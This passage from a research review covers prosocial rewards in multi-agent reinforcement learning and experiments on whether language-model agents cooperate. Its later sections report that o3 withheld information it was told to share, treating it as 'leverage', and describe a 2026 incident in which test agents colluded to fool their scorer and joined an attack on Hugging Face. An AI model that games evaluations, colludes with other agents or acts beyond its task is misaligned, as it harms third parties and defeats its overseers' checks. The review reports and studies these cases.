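A single prosocial agent had less influence in larger groups. In one game, five agents played on a network, and each chose one action to use with all its neighbours. In a star network, where four agents interact only with the one in the centre, making the central agent prosocial greatly improved the group's chances of cooperating. When all five were connected to one another, one prosocial agent made little difference. In a third game, five players each chose an effort level from 0 to 5. Effort reduced a player's own reward, but everyone shared a benefit that depended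 on the lowest effort in the group. Coordination was poor even when all five were prosocial and the benefit was large. More altruism would not have helped, since an agent that raises its effort alone benefits nobody.

The effect of prosocial rewards also depended on how easily agents could discover the benefits of cooperation by exploring. In a grid version of the stag hunt, the stag chased whichever agent was closer and hurt any agent that met it alone. The chased agent usually ran into the stag before its partner happened to arrive, so even a prosocial agent learned to keep away, and making one agent prosocial helped little. It helped more in a game about waiting for plants to ripen, where agents moving at random often picked a ripe plant by luck and found that this rewarded both agents.

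In all these experiments the agents learned together from scratch, and the researchers scored them only with the partners they had learned with. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a selfish agent does better if its partner can't adapt, and that in a social dilemma a partner may exploit a prosocial agent.

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, object that rewarding agents for others' gains assumes somebody can force agents to be prosocial. They left their agents selfish but let them give away some of their reward during training. A gift makes hunting less risky for the partner, and pairs more often learned to hunt together. The objection is weaker when a developer changes only its own agent, but it applies fully when every agent must be prosocial.

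### Disliking inequality: Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues moved to real social dilemmas, using two five-player games that have since become standard tests. Both games take place on a grid and last 1,000 steps, and agents receive a reward of 1 for each apple they collect.

In **Cleanup**, apples grow in an orchard only if a separate river is clean enough. Waste builds up in the river, and each round starts with too much waste for any apples to grow. An agent has to leave the orchard to clean the river, and it gets no reward for cleaning. Cleanup is a public goods game because everyone can eat the apples that one agent's cleaning produces.

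In **Harvest**, apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby. An empty spot has a 5% chance per step of regrowing an apple if at least three others are close, 0.5% if only one is, and no chance if none are. If agents pick every apple in an area, none grow back there for the rest of the round. In both games, an agent can also fine another, which reduces its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

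The researchers did not reward agents directly for others' gains. They used inequity aversion, a model from behavioural economics in which people dislike unequal outcomes:

U_i = r_i − a × (average amount by which others are ahead of i) − b × (average amount by which i is ahead of others)

Both averages include all the other players, and anyone who isn't ahead (or behind) counts as zero. Hughes and colleagues loosely call the dislike of being behind "envy" and the dislike of being ahead "guilt". Because agents collect apples at different times, the comparison uses a running total of each agent's recent rewards.

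In the prisoner's dilemma, inequity aversion works differently from a fixed weight on others' rewards. Against a cooperator, an inequity-averse agent gets 2 for cooperating and 3 − 3b for defecting, so it prefers to cooperate if b exceeds 1/3. Against a defector, it gets −3a for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it defects whatever a and b are. An agent that gives others' rewards a weight w above 1/2 would cooperate in both cases. When b exceeds 1/3, inequity aversion therefore makes the game resemble a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable.

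Guilt and envy helped in different games. In a group of five guilty agents playing Cleanup, two regularly cleaned up large amounts of waste, and the group's total reward was high. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, because fining other agents doesn't remove waste. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but one envious agent among five was enough to make harvesting sustainable, because it fined agents who took too much. The group lost a huge amount of reward to these fines.

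The envious agent can hardly be called prosocial, because it gives negative weight to the gains of anyone ahead of it. In Harvest, this happened to protect the apples. In a separate two-player test, one agent could press a button that removed the other's uncollected apples. Envious agents pressed it when the other had started with more, although they gained no apples by doing so.

The guilt and envy signals helped partly because they were immediate. When the researchers delayed either signal, its benefit disappeared. An agent that is penalized as soon as it pulls ahead doesn't have to discover the long-term consequences of its greed. The added reward therefore made learning easier as well as changing the agents' motives, which suggests that some learners defect partly because they fail to learn those consequences.

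All five agents again learned together, without outsiders. Hughes and colleagues varied how many agents were averse to inequality, and found that guilt worked only if a large share of the group had it. They describe the guilty agents as "quite exploitable".

### Mixed populations and the lazy agent problem

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether it helps if agents differ in their concern for others. They gave each agent a preferred split of rewards, written as an angle. The observed angle is arctan(average reward of the others / own reward), and an agent learns from

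U_i = r_i − k × |preferred angle − observed angle|

At 0° the agent is rewarded for getting everything itself, at 45° for an equal split, and at 90° for the others getting everything. The weight k sets how much the split counts compared with apples.

Each population had 30 agents, and five of them played together in each round of Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. All agents in a uniform population had the same angle, while angles in a mixed population varied around an average. Equality is 1 if all agents earn the same amount and 0 if one agent earns everything.

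| Population | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | −10 | 0.16 | 588 | 0.90 |
| Uniform, 45° | 1 | 0.54 | 666 | 0.97 |
| Uniform, 90° | 564 | 0.41 | 1,553 | 0.29 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 6 | 0.38 | 764 | 0.95 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,939 | 0.87 | 1,168 | 0.76 |

The uniform 45° population earned almost nothing in Cleanup. One likely reason is that the formula depends only on the ratio of rewards, so wanting an equal split gives an agent no extra reason to increase the total. Both papers call their agents prosocial, but an agent with α = 0.5 in Peysakhovich and Lerer's formula does have that extra reason.

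The uniform 90° populations earned much more reward in total but divided it very unequally. Most agents worked for the group, while a few specialised in collecting apples, even though all of them were meant to be altruistic. McKee and colleagues treat this as a variant of the *lazy agent problem*, which can arise when agents learn from a shared reward. In this variant, some agents do the prosocial work for all.

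McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity solves this problem, but their evidence for that is weaker than it looks. The best mixed populations had an average angle of 75°, and there was no uniform population at 75° to compare them with. At 45°, where the two can be compared directly, the mixed populations did only slightly better in total, and the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. In HarvestPatch, mixed populations with a high average angle tended to have somewhat higher median rewards when their angles were more widely spread, but Cleanup showed no clear effect of this kind. A high but not extreme concern for others may explain much of the result.

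The agents in this study played with changing combinations of partners, which is a harder test than playing with the same four every time. But all the partners came from the population they had trained in, so the study doesn't test how they would treat agents from outside that population.

Other researchers have found the same division into workers and collectors. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) reports that when four agents learned from the group's total reward, one monopolised the apples while another mostly cleaned. When Kong and colleagues trained four agents on the group's total reward, two earned nothing. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), five agents rewarded for one another's gains collected 1,530 apples in Cleanup, the most of any group. But the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning,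 and the poorest got no apples.

This division of labour follows from the reward. An agent that values an apple equally whoever eats it doesn't care who cleans, and specialising saves everybody the walk between river and orchard. The arrangement is a success if judged by social welfare alone, but it looks worse if each agent works for a different user, because the cleaner's user gets nothing. An agent that has only ever cleaned may also keep cleaning when it joins a group that needs something else.

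Kong and colleagues also put a single agent trained on the group's total reward among three selfish learners in Cleanup. It did all the cleaning and earned nothing while the others ate, since a selfish agent in Cleanup does best when another agent cleans. In the stag hunt, by contrast, one prosocial agent could draw its partner into cooperating and gain by it, because even a selfish partner does better hunting the stag once it expects company.

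Kong and colleagues propose an alternative agent that gives part of its reward to others according to how much their actions seem to have helped it. In a group with three selfish learners, this agent raised the group's total reward about as much as the self-sacrificing one had. It did so by rewarding one of the others for cleaning, and it kept some reward for itself. When its partners' behaviour was fixed, it gave more to one that always cleaned than to one that never did.

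Another remedy is to put fairness into the reward. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, used a formula that for two agents is

U = (α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on the agent's own reward, and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. With α = 1/2 and ρ = 1, rewards of 10 and 0 are worth 5, the same as 5 and 5. With ρ = −1, the equal split is still worth 5, but the unequal one is worth nothing. In Cleanup and Harvest, agents with this kind of reward earned more in total, and more equally, than either selfish or inequity-averse agents. Altruism mainly encouraged them to contribute, and fairness led them to share the work.

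### Learners with different moral rewards

So far the agents differed only in how much they cared about payoffs. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, mixed agents with different ideas of what is right. Sixteen agents played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent chose a partner after seeing what everybody had done last, and then played one round. Selfish agents learned from their payoffs. The four prosocial types learned from these rewards:

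- *Utilitarian*: the sum of both players' payoffs, which means w = 1.
- *Norm-following*: −5 for defecting against a partner whose last move was to cooperate, and otherwise 0.
- *Equality*: 1 if the two payoffs are equal, and less the further apart they are.
- *Kindness*: 5 for cooperating, whatever the result.

There were also four antisocial types with the opposite aims. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each other type.

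Cooperation was highest, at about 70%, in populations where most agents were utilitarian or kind. This doesn't show that they influenced the rest, because 11 of the 16 agents in these populations (69%) had prosocial rewards, and the rate would be about the same if those 11 cooperated and the other five defected. Selfish agents did mostly defect, and even among a utilitarian majority their cooperation fell to about 10%.

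Selfish agents cooperated most, nearly 40% of the time, where the majority wanted equality. The equality-minded agents were not especially cooperative themselves, because mutual defection gives equal payoffs just as mutual cooperation does. But an agent that wants equal payoffs tries to match its partner's move, so selfish agents may have found that their cooperation was sometimes returned, which gave them a reason to cooperate that unconditionally kind partners did not.

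Norm-following agents learned to cooperate almost always, yet they preferred partners that defected and exploited them. Learners in this experiment acted at random 5% of the time, so an agent paired with a cooperator would occasionally defect by accident and incur the penalty for defecting against a cooperator. Choosing a habitual defector avoided that risk. Norm-followers ended up with the lowest game payoffs of any type, and some of the antisocial agents did especially well among them.

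Part of this is due to how Tennant and colleagues set up the rewards. The moral reward replaced the game payoff, so a norm-following agent lost no reward when a partner exploited it. An agent that was also rewarded for its own payoff would have had an incentive to avoid defectors. Still, the rule sounds sensible, and a developer who tested it with assigned partners would have seen only reliable cooperation. The flaw appeared when agents could choose their partners.

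These agents also learned together, and they kept learning throughout. Their population included hostile agents, a tougher setting than a group of identical altruists, but every agent had thousands of episodes to adapt to them. None of the four main studies trained a prosocial agent in one population and then tested it among agents from another.

### Estimating others' rewards and calibrating guilt

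Mohamed and colleagues trained agents without showing them the other agents' rewards. Each agent learned to predict its own reward from what it saw and did, then used what it had learned to estimate others' rewards from what it saw them do. An agent that had earned 10 for reaching an open door would estimate that another agent reaching the door had also earned 10.

Agents that had to estimate others' rewards often still learned to cooperate. In a game called Escape Room, at least three of five agents must pull a lever at the same moment, and lose 1 point each, so that the other two can leave and gain 10 each. Selfish agents never learned to pull it. The best agents using estimated rewards reached the highest possible total of 17, as did agents that saw the true rewards. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents using estimates shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally, and collected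 about 12% fewer apples than the most productive group. These agents also took into account what others could expect to earn next, so they didn't mistake an agent that was busy cleaning for one that was badly off.

In Escape Room, though, the same agents lost reward by pulling the lever in every episode. Adding a record of who had done well in the past spread this loss among the agents, but the group then earned only about a quarter of the possible total. The agents were now willing to share the task but had no way to tell whose turn it was.

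Having agents estimate others' rewards from their own experience works best if everyone values the same things. When two of the five agents in Cleanup valued apples twice as much as the others did, the group still cooperated, but no method gave those two more apples. The agents also needed to see, during training, what the others observed and did. An assistant dealing with strangers online usually can't see that.

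Another new idea is to take the strength of the prosocial reward from human data. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, used records of 40 people who chose between a safe payment and a gamble, sometimes for themselves and a partner. The researchers estimated how much more a partner's bad result lowered people's happiness when they had made the choice themselves than when the partner had. They then trained two agents on a similar task. An agent that gambled received

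its own payoff − 1.118 × (the partner's shortfall below the gamble's average payoff)

These agents chose the safe option 46% of the time, close to the 48% for humans. Selfish agents chose it 10% of the time, and agents with a weight of 1 chose it 40% of the time.

The match is weak evidence that the calibration works. The estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39, so the data are compatible with no guilt or with a weight many times larger. Mehta and Shah trained each version with only one random seed, so chance may account for the difference between weights of 1 and 1.118. The task isn't a social dilemma, because neither agent can free-ride on the other. The selfish agents had the highest total reward and the guilty agents had the lowest, although the guilt penalty itself may account for part of that gap. Matching human choices is also a different aim from getting a group to cooperate.

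In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) placed agents in a social network and varied which neighbours' gains they were rewarded for, such as those of neighbours who shared a mutual contact. The choice of neighbours changed how often agents fined others in Harvest and how much they cleaned in Cleanup. Two agents that give the same weight to others' gains can therefore behave differently because of their positions in the network.

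### How strong should the added reward be?

Researchers usually choose how much weight agents give to others' rewards by trial and error. McKee and colleagues tried a range of weights and settled on 0.2 for HarvestPatch and 0.1 for Cleanup. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with a weight of 5 on earning less than others and 0.05 on earning more. These weights don't carry over from one formula to another, and often don't carry over from one game to another.

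Too much concern for others can be as bad as too little. When Mohamed and colleagues gave agents the true rewards and a strong dislike of being ahead, the agents in Cleanup stopped eating apples, since each apple put them ahead of somebody, so the researchers had to use a weak penalty for being ahead. In their version of Harvest, inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards stopped harvesting almost entirely or fined one another, and finished with an average total of −1,935. The 2025 fairness paper also found that inequity-averse agents failed to learn in its four-player Cleanup, so Hughes and colleagues' success in Cleanup depends on the details of the setup.

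Peysakhovich and Lerer point to two further drawbacks. An agent that cares almost only about its partner may make sacrifices that lower the pair's total reward, though this can't happen in their formula if α is at most 0.5 and the agent chooses correctly. Other agents' rewards also add noise. If an agent's actions have little effect on those rewards, most of the variation in the reward it learns from comes from things it didn't do, and it learns more slowly.

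A weight can also look adequate in tuning and fail later. Mohamed and colleagues chose a fairly low weight for one type of agent in Escape Room because it had been enough in trial runs, but in new runs the agents reached only about half of the best total. The choice also depends on how success is measured. Across the settings they tried in Cleanup, picking the one with the most apples favoured agents that saw the true rewards and split into eaters and cleaners, while a measure that also counts how evenly agents share the apples favoured agents that used estimates.

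These researchers searched for a good weight by repeatedly training the whole group and observing its behavior. A developer training one agent for release can't repeat that search on the real population, because most of the other agents belong to someone else.

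## Do today's language models cooperate with one another by default?

Developers don't give commercial language models a set weight on other agents' rewards, and any concern a model shows for other agents is largely a side effect of training for other purposes. To find out how much concern models show, researchers put finished models in groups and watch what they do. This method tests the agents that people use, though it can't separate the effect of safety training from that of the rest of the training.

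Results vary a lot between models. Some withhold help they could give at no loss to themselves, and others keep contributing to a common fund that protects nobody.

### Early results

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which copies of a model share a resource that regrows. In the fishing version, five agents use a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, then see what everybody took and discuss it. The remaining fish double in number, up to the limit, so the group can safely take 50 tons a month from a full lake. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good. The researchers worded the instructions to avoid suggesting either greed or restraint. GPT-4o, the best of 15 models, sustained the resource for 12 months in 53% of runs across three such scenarios, and most models never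 did.

Much of this failure was probably due to a lack of ability, since even a selfish agent has a reason to leave fish for next month if it plans ahead. Models that were better at forming beliefs about other agents lasted longer, and groups also lasted longer when agents were prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

Newer models still have trouble with this kind of task. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on a similar lake. Each of the five agents had to catch seven units a round to stay in the game, or 35 in total, and a full lake could supply 50. Groups that couldn't make laws got through 12 rounds without anyone starving in only 52.5% of runs.

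The best-known result from 2025 concerns reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a pot, which grew by 60% before the group shared it equally. Agents also chose each round whether to join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. If we ignore rewards and punishments, the formula given earlier implies that an agent in a group of seven should contribute only if w is above 0.56.

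The four conventional models never free-rode, which the researchers defined as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as the 18.3 that people gave in a similar experiment. However, people mostly punished one another, while the models mostly handed out rewards. Among OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini free-rode 69% of the time and o1-preview 51%.

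This is weaker evidence against reasoning than it seems, because the two groups of models differed in other ways too. The researchers ran only one model, o3-mini, at several levels of reasoning effort. It free-rode 7% of the time at low effort, never at medium and 30% of the time at high, but its average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. The high-effort figures come from a single run, as do those for o1-preview. Newer models also mostly defected in CoopEval, a more recent benchmark, when they played one-shot games with no added rules.

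### Withholding help that costs nothing

In a public goods game, an agent has to give something up to help the group. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents can help without giving anything up. Ten copies of a model work for an imaginary company, and each always has two tasks to complete. Each task requires four pieces of information out of 100, and other agents hold most of those four at first. Agents can request and send as many pieces as they like without penalty, and they keep a copy of whatever they send.

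Each agent earns revenue only from the tasks it completes, but the prompt tells every agent to maximise the whole system's revenue and cooperate with the others. A selfish agent would be indifferent to sending information, while an obedient one would send whatever the others asked for.

A simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits its tasks immediately completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, and OpenAI's o3 only 17%.

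Yadav's team automated one side of the exchange at a time to find out whether agents were unable or unwilling to cooperate. In one condition, software made all the requests, and the agents decided whether to answer them. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, and the agents decided what to ask for. If a model does well with automated replies but badly with automated requests, it can do the work but isn't sending others what they need.

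The researchers also tried two remedies. One was a bonus for each piece of information sent, worth 10% of the revenue from a task. The other was a short protocol telling agents to request everything they need, send what others request, and submit tasks as soon as possible. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the 204.

| Model | Unaided | Requests automated | Replies automated | With bonus | With protocol |
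|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 80 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 62 | 69 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 60 | 63 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 67 | 77 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 49 | 31 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 7 | 10 |

By this test, o3 and GPT-5-mini were able to cooperate but tended not to, while GPT-4.1-mini did poorly at everything. The private notes that o3 wrote each round support this. In 39% of them, it used phrases about withholding information or gaining leverage, such as "Q50 (value 100) will be a great bargaining chip". Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never used such phrases in their notes. o3 was treating the exchange as a negotiation, although the other agents would have lost nothing by helping it.

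The evidence that o3-mini is unwilling to cooperate is much weaker. Yadav and colleagues count it among the unwilling models because it did so badly with automated requests. But without automation it answered 95% of requests, and only 0.1% of its notes mentioned withholding or leverage. Even with automated requests, the agents still had to submit their own tasks, and o3-mini submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the information, while o3 submitted only 43%. Some of what the researchers count as unwillingness may therefore be confusion, perhaps because the agents received so many automatic messages.

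The remedies are also hard to interpret. The bonus almost tripled o3's output, as one would expect if o3 had been indifferent to helping without a reward. But an agent trying to maximise the system's revenue might also count the bonuses as revenue, or take them as a sign that sending information matters. GPT-5-mini improved more with explicit instructions than with the bonus, so it may have failed to infer that cooperating meant answering every request. That explanation fits o3 less well, since it reached only 31% even when explicitly instructed to send what others asked for.

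Competition may also have contributed, since the prompt showed agents how much each of the others had earned. When the researchers hid this information along with public messages and the agents' earlier notes, GPT-5-mini completed 49% more tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15% fewer, perhaps because it had been using the information to coordinate.

Larger groups achieved a smaller share of what was possible. When the number of agents doubled from 10 to 20, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 65% to 51% of the best possible total, and DeepSeek-R1 completed no more tasks than before.

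Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its score (r = 0.16), but they tested only eight models, too few to rule out a trend in either direction. All eight date from 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

### A fair share, whatever the risk

Models can also cooperate when doing so makes the group worse off. In the six-player collective risk game discussed earlier, a group that misses its target loses its savings with probability p. The group does best if each player contributes nothing when p is below one half and 20 units when p is above one half. Huynh and colleagues found that four of their five models contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. Those four models' average contributions changed by at most 0.2 units as p passed one half.

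In the original experiment, which used the same rules, human groups responded to risk. Half of them reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached it every time at every level of risk. They did better than the human groups when the target was worth reaching, but they also paid to reach it when it wasn't.

Extreme caution might explain paying 20 units to avoid a 10% risk of losing everything, but it can't explain the contributions at zero risk. Huynh's team also checked whether the models understood the odds by asking them, in separate conversations, whether paying a fair share or paying nothing would earn more on average. Three of the five models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) usually answered correctly for each level of risk, but in the game they contributed nearly the same amount regardless of the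 risk.

The models responded more to their partners than to the risk, but not very well. In 1,000 games, a single model played with five simple programs that either always contributed the same amount or copied the group. The model played optimally in 186 of these games, and in all 186 the optimal choice happened to be the fair share. When the programs contributed nothing, the group could never reach the target. The models still contributed 8 to 20 units on average before this was certain, and Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 contributed another 11 or 12 afterwards. Some models also took advantage of generous partners. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units when playing with five copies of Grok, which habitually contributes too much.

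A strategy that works well among copies of one model can fail when different models play together. Qwen3-235B typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups made up only of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents never missed the target, but when one Qwen agent joined five Gemini agents, they reached it in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini agents contributed exactly their share, which left no surplus to cover Qwen's missing contribution. A developer who had tested only groups of Gemini agents would not have predicted this failure.

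### Agents that gave up their own chances

In July 2026, OpenAI gave a cybersecurity test to tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately, but some of them helped one another. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

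Some of the agents' tasks were impossible because of flaws in the test, and agents worked together on ways to fool the program that scored them. Sometimes one agent had to try something that would probably ruin its own attempt so that the others could learn from the result. One agent with a large budget left hesitated to do this but agreed after others urged it to, reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. It appears to have run it after a third agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that its own task was already lost and that the result would save hundreds of others.

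Agents also shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks. Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents didn't free-ride and were often eager to take on part of a larger project. By contrast, o3 held back information that it could have shared without losing anything.

These sacrifices don't show that the agents cared much about one another. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of completing its own task and can give up this chance to raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It loses 0.01 expected successes and the others gain 3, so the sacrifice is worthwhile if w is above about 0.003. Several of the agents that sacrificed themselves also believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Agents that thought they still had a good chance could be less generous. One removed an experiment it had prepared for the group because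 the risk to its own task was too high.

Helping others was also a minority motive for joining the attack. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these agents, 21 showed a wish to help peers or the collective, and 97 showed interest in the scoring program. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

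Nobody outside the group wanted this cooperation, however strong the agents' motives for it. Hammond and colleagues call such cooperation collusion. Here it helped the agents cheat on a test and break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Greater concern for fellow agents would not have protected the company.

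Sociologist Or Rubin of Tel Aviv University suggests three explanations for the sacrifices in i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026). Agents may give in to pressure because they were trained to be agreeable, they may have learned patterns of solidarity from human writing, or developers may have trained some of them to pursue shared goals. The first explanation fits the cases where other agents pushed hard, but Rubin presents all three as hypotheses.

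Rehm's fishery experiment suggests that pressure and wording matter a lot. When the lake could not feed everyone, agents could propose laws that removed a member of the group, and a preview showed whom a law would remove. In seven of eight models, agents were less likely to vote for their own proposal if it removed them than if it removed someone else. For Qwen 3.5 122B, support was 85% when the law removed another agent and 3% when it removed its proposer.

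In a separate test, Rehm kept the law the same and changed one sentence in the prompt. The share of agents voting for their own removal ranged from 2.5% to 91% depending on the sentence, and appeals to the community raised it. The OpenAI agents were reading a message board full of such appeals, and those appeals may have had a similar effect.

### Obedience or disposition?

A model that defects when a researcher tells it to maximise its own score is following instructions. It might have cooperated just as readily if asked to, so its defection is poor evidence of how it behaves by default.

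This objection is decisive for some experiments. Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer to groups of GPT-4o agents and told it to maximise its own profit and ignore the welfare of others. Survival fell from 53% to 33%. The drop is evidence of how vulnerable the groups were, but not of how the newcomer would behave by default, since it was instructed to be selfish.

The objection does not hold for o3's behaviour in the information-sharing task, because o3 was instructed to maximise the group's revenue and disobeyed by withholding information.

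The public goods experiment is less clear-cut, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave the agents no goal. One o1-mini agent adopted its own, explaining that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". But a model without a stated goal has to guess what the prompt's writer wants, and it may infer from a page of payoff rules that it should earn as much as possible. The prompt in the collective risk game instead encouraged agents to contribute, by calling the pool a "climate account" and saying that the group "must" reach its target.

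When Huynh and colleagues told agents that only their own cash mattered, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's contribution at zero risk fell from 20 units to 1.4, similar to the drop described earlier for Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models were therefore generous at zero risk by default, but one sentence of instruction removed most of that generosity.

At a risk of 10%, though, both models contributed about 20 units under the same selfish instruction. An agent that keeps all 40 of its units would have at least 36 left on average, compared with at most 20 if it contributes its share. Unless the models were extremely cautious, they weren't just following the instruction. The experiment tested only one wording of the selfish goal and no matching instruction to care about the group, so it's unclear how much other instructions would change the models' contributions.

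A default that disappears on request is little help in predicting what happens after release, because users give their agents goals and many will ask for the best result for themselves. A model's habit of sharing fairly won't protect other people if it ends as soon as a user says that only their own money matters.

### Have the models seen these games before?

Many textbooks and websites discuss prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, so a model may be repeating an answer it has read. Some of the explanations in the public goods experiment sound like a game theory course. Agents in groups where cooperation collapsed appealed to Nash equilibrium 32 percentage points more often than agents in groups that cooperated.

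Researchers have tried disguising the games. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their game as a narrative for Llama 3.3 and o1-mini, and the contrast between cooperation and defection largely remained. Huynh and colleagues removed the name of the game and its moral language, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still contributed 19.9 units at zero risk, compared with 20 before. These checks make it unlikely that the models were reacting only to a familiar name, but the models may still have recognised the structure of the game.

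Less familiar settings are a better test. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest in which entrants built agents for social situations such as haggling and collective action by workers. The organisers tested the agents with unfamiliar partners in scenarios the entrants had not seen. Some agents did moderately well at negotiating but struggled to persuade others or enforce a norm. The entrants were trying to build cooperative agents, so the contest measured what they could achieve with 2024 technology, not what a model does by default.

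The information-sharing task, where o3 withheld information, and the OpenAI incident, where agents made sacrifices for one another, are better evidence about default behaviour. Neither resembles a standard textbook game, so memorised answers to famous games can't easily explain the behaviour in either. Memorised answers could explain the fair shares in the collective risk game, because most of the models contributed the same amount whatever the risk, as an agent repeating a stock answer would.

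## Can language models be trained to cooperate, and does the training carry over?

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) examined which stages of training make language models more or less cooperative. It compared three successive versions of each of seven small open models. The first version was trained only to predict text, the second was then trained on example answers, and the third was trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds in each of seven games.

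In one of these games, each of three players decides whether to cooperate by giving up some of its own payoff to benefit the other two. When agents could see up to 40 past rounds, the text-only versions cooperated about 54% of the time, the second versions 14% and the final versions 10%. Some of the text-only versions' cooperation may have been random, since their rate hardly changed when the researchers made cooperating more worthwhile. Longer histories also reduced cooperation more after training. Across six games, showing agents 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the text-only versions, 8 in the second versions and 11 in the final ones.

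None of this training aimed to make models cooperate with other agents, so the fall isn't evidence against prosocial training. But it affects how developers should test such training, because a model that cooperates more than another in single decisions could cooperate equally or less in repeated play.

### Rewarding moral choices

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) trained a language model to cooperate by rewarding moral choices in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model, Google's Gemma2-2b, has about 2 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It chose one of two actions each round, and a program used both players' choices to calculate the reward for reinforcement learning.

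The partner was either a second language model that was also learning or tit-for-tat, a fixed program that copies the other player's last move. Training lasted 1,000 episodes, and the researchers compared four rewards.

| Reward | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Game | Its own payoff |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting against a partner that has just cooperated, otherwise 0 |
| Utilitarian | The sum of both payoffs |
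| Mixed | Its own payoff, with the deontological penalty |

With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 used earlier, a model that looks only at the current round should respond differently to each of these rewards. The utilitarian reward sets w at 1, so cooperating is always best. Under the mixed reward, defecting gains the model 1 but loses it 3 if its partner has just cooperated, and still gains it 1 if its partner has just defected, so this reward favours something close to tit-for-tat. The deontological reward alone does not penalise the model for being exploited, and the norm-following agents in the same researchers' population of 16 simple learners had the same weakness.

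Training with moral rewards led the model to cooperate, whether or not it had first learned to defect by training on the game's own payoffs. A developer could therefore use these rewards to undo a selfish strategy as well as to prevent one.

Tennant and colleagues then tried the trained models on four other two-player games. Some of the training carried over, but the utilitarian model kept cooperating even where that was the wrong choice. It seems to have learned to pick the cooperative action rather than to compare total payoffs. Swapping the action labels or reordering the payoff table also broke the trained behaviour, and without any payoffs the models chose almost at random. So the trained cooperation depended partly on how the prompt presented the game.

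Larger models are probably less fragile, but presentation can still change their answers. According to the Centre for Human Progress's *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), four frontier models changed their moral judgments in up to 22% of cases when the same considerations were presented in a different order.

### Learning from worked examples

Instead of rewarding a model's own choices, a developer can show it the right ones. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, calculated those choices from an explicit formula. Their moral agent is *homo moralis*, a model from economics that balances self-interest against the question "what if everyone acted as I do?":

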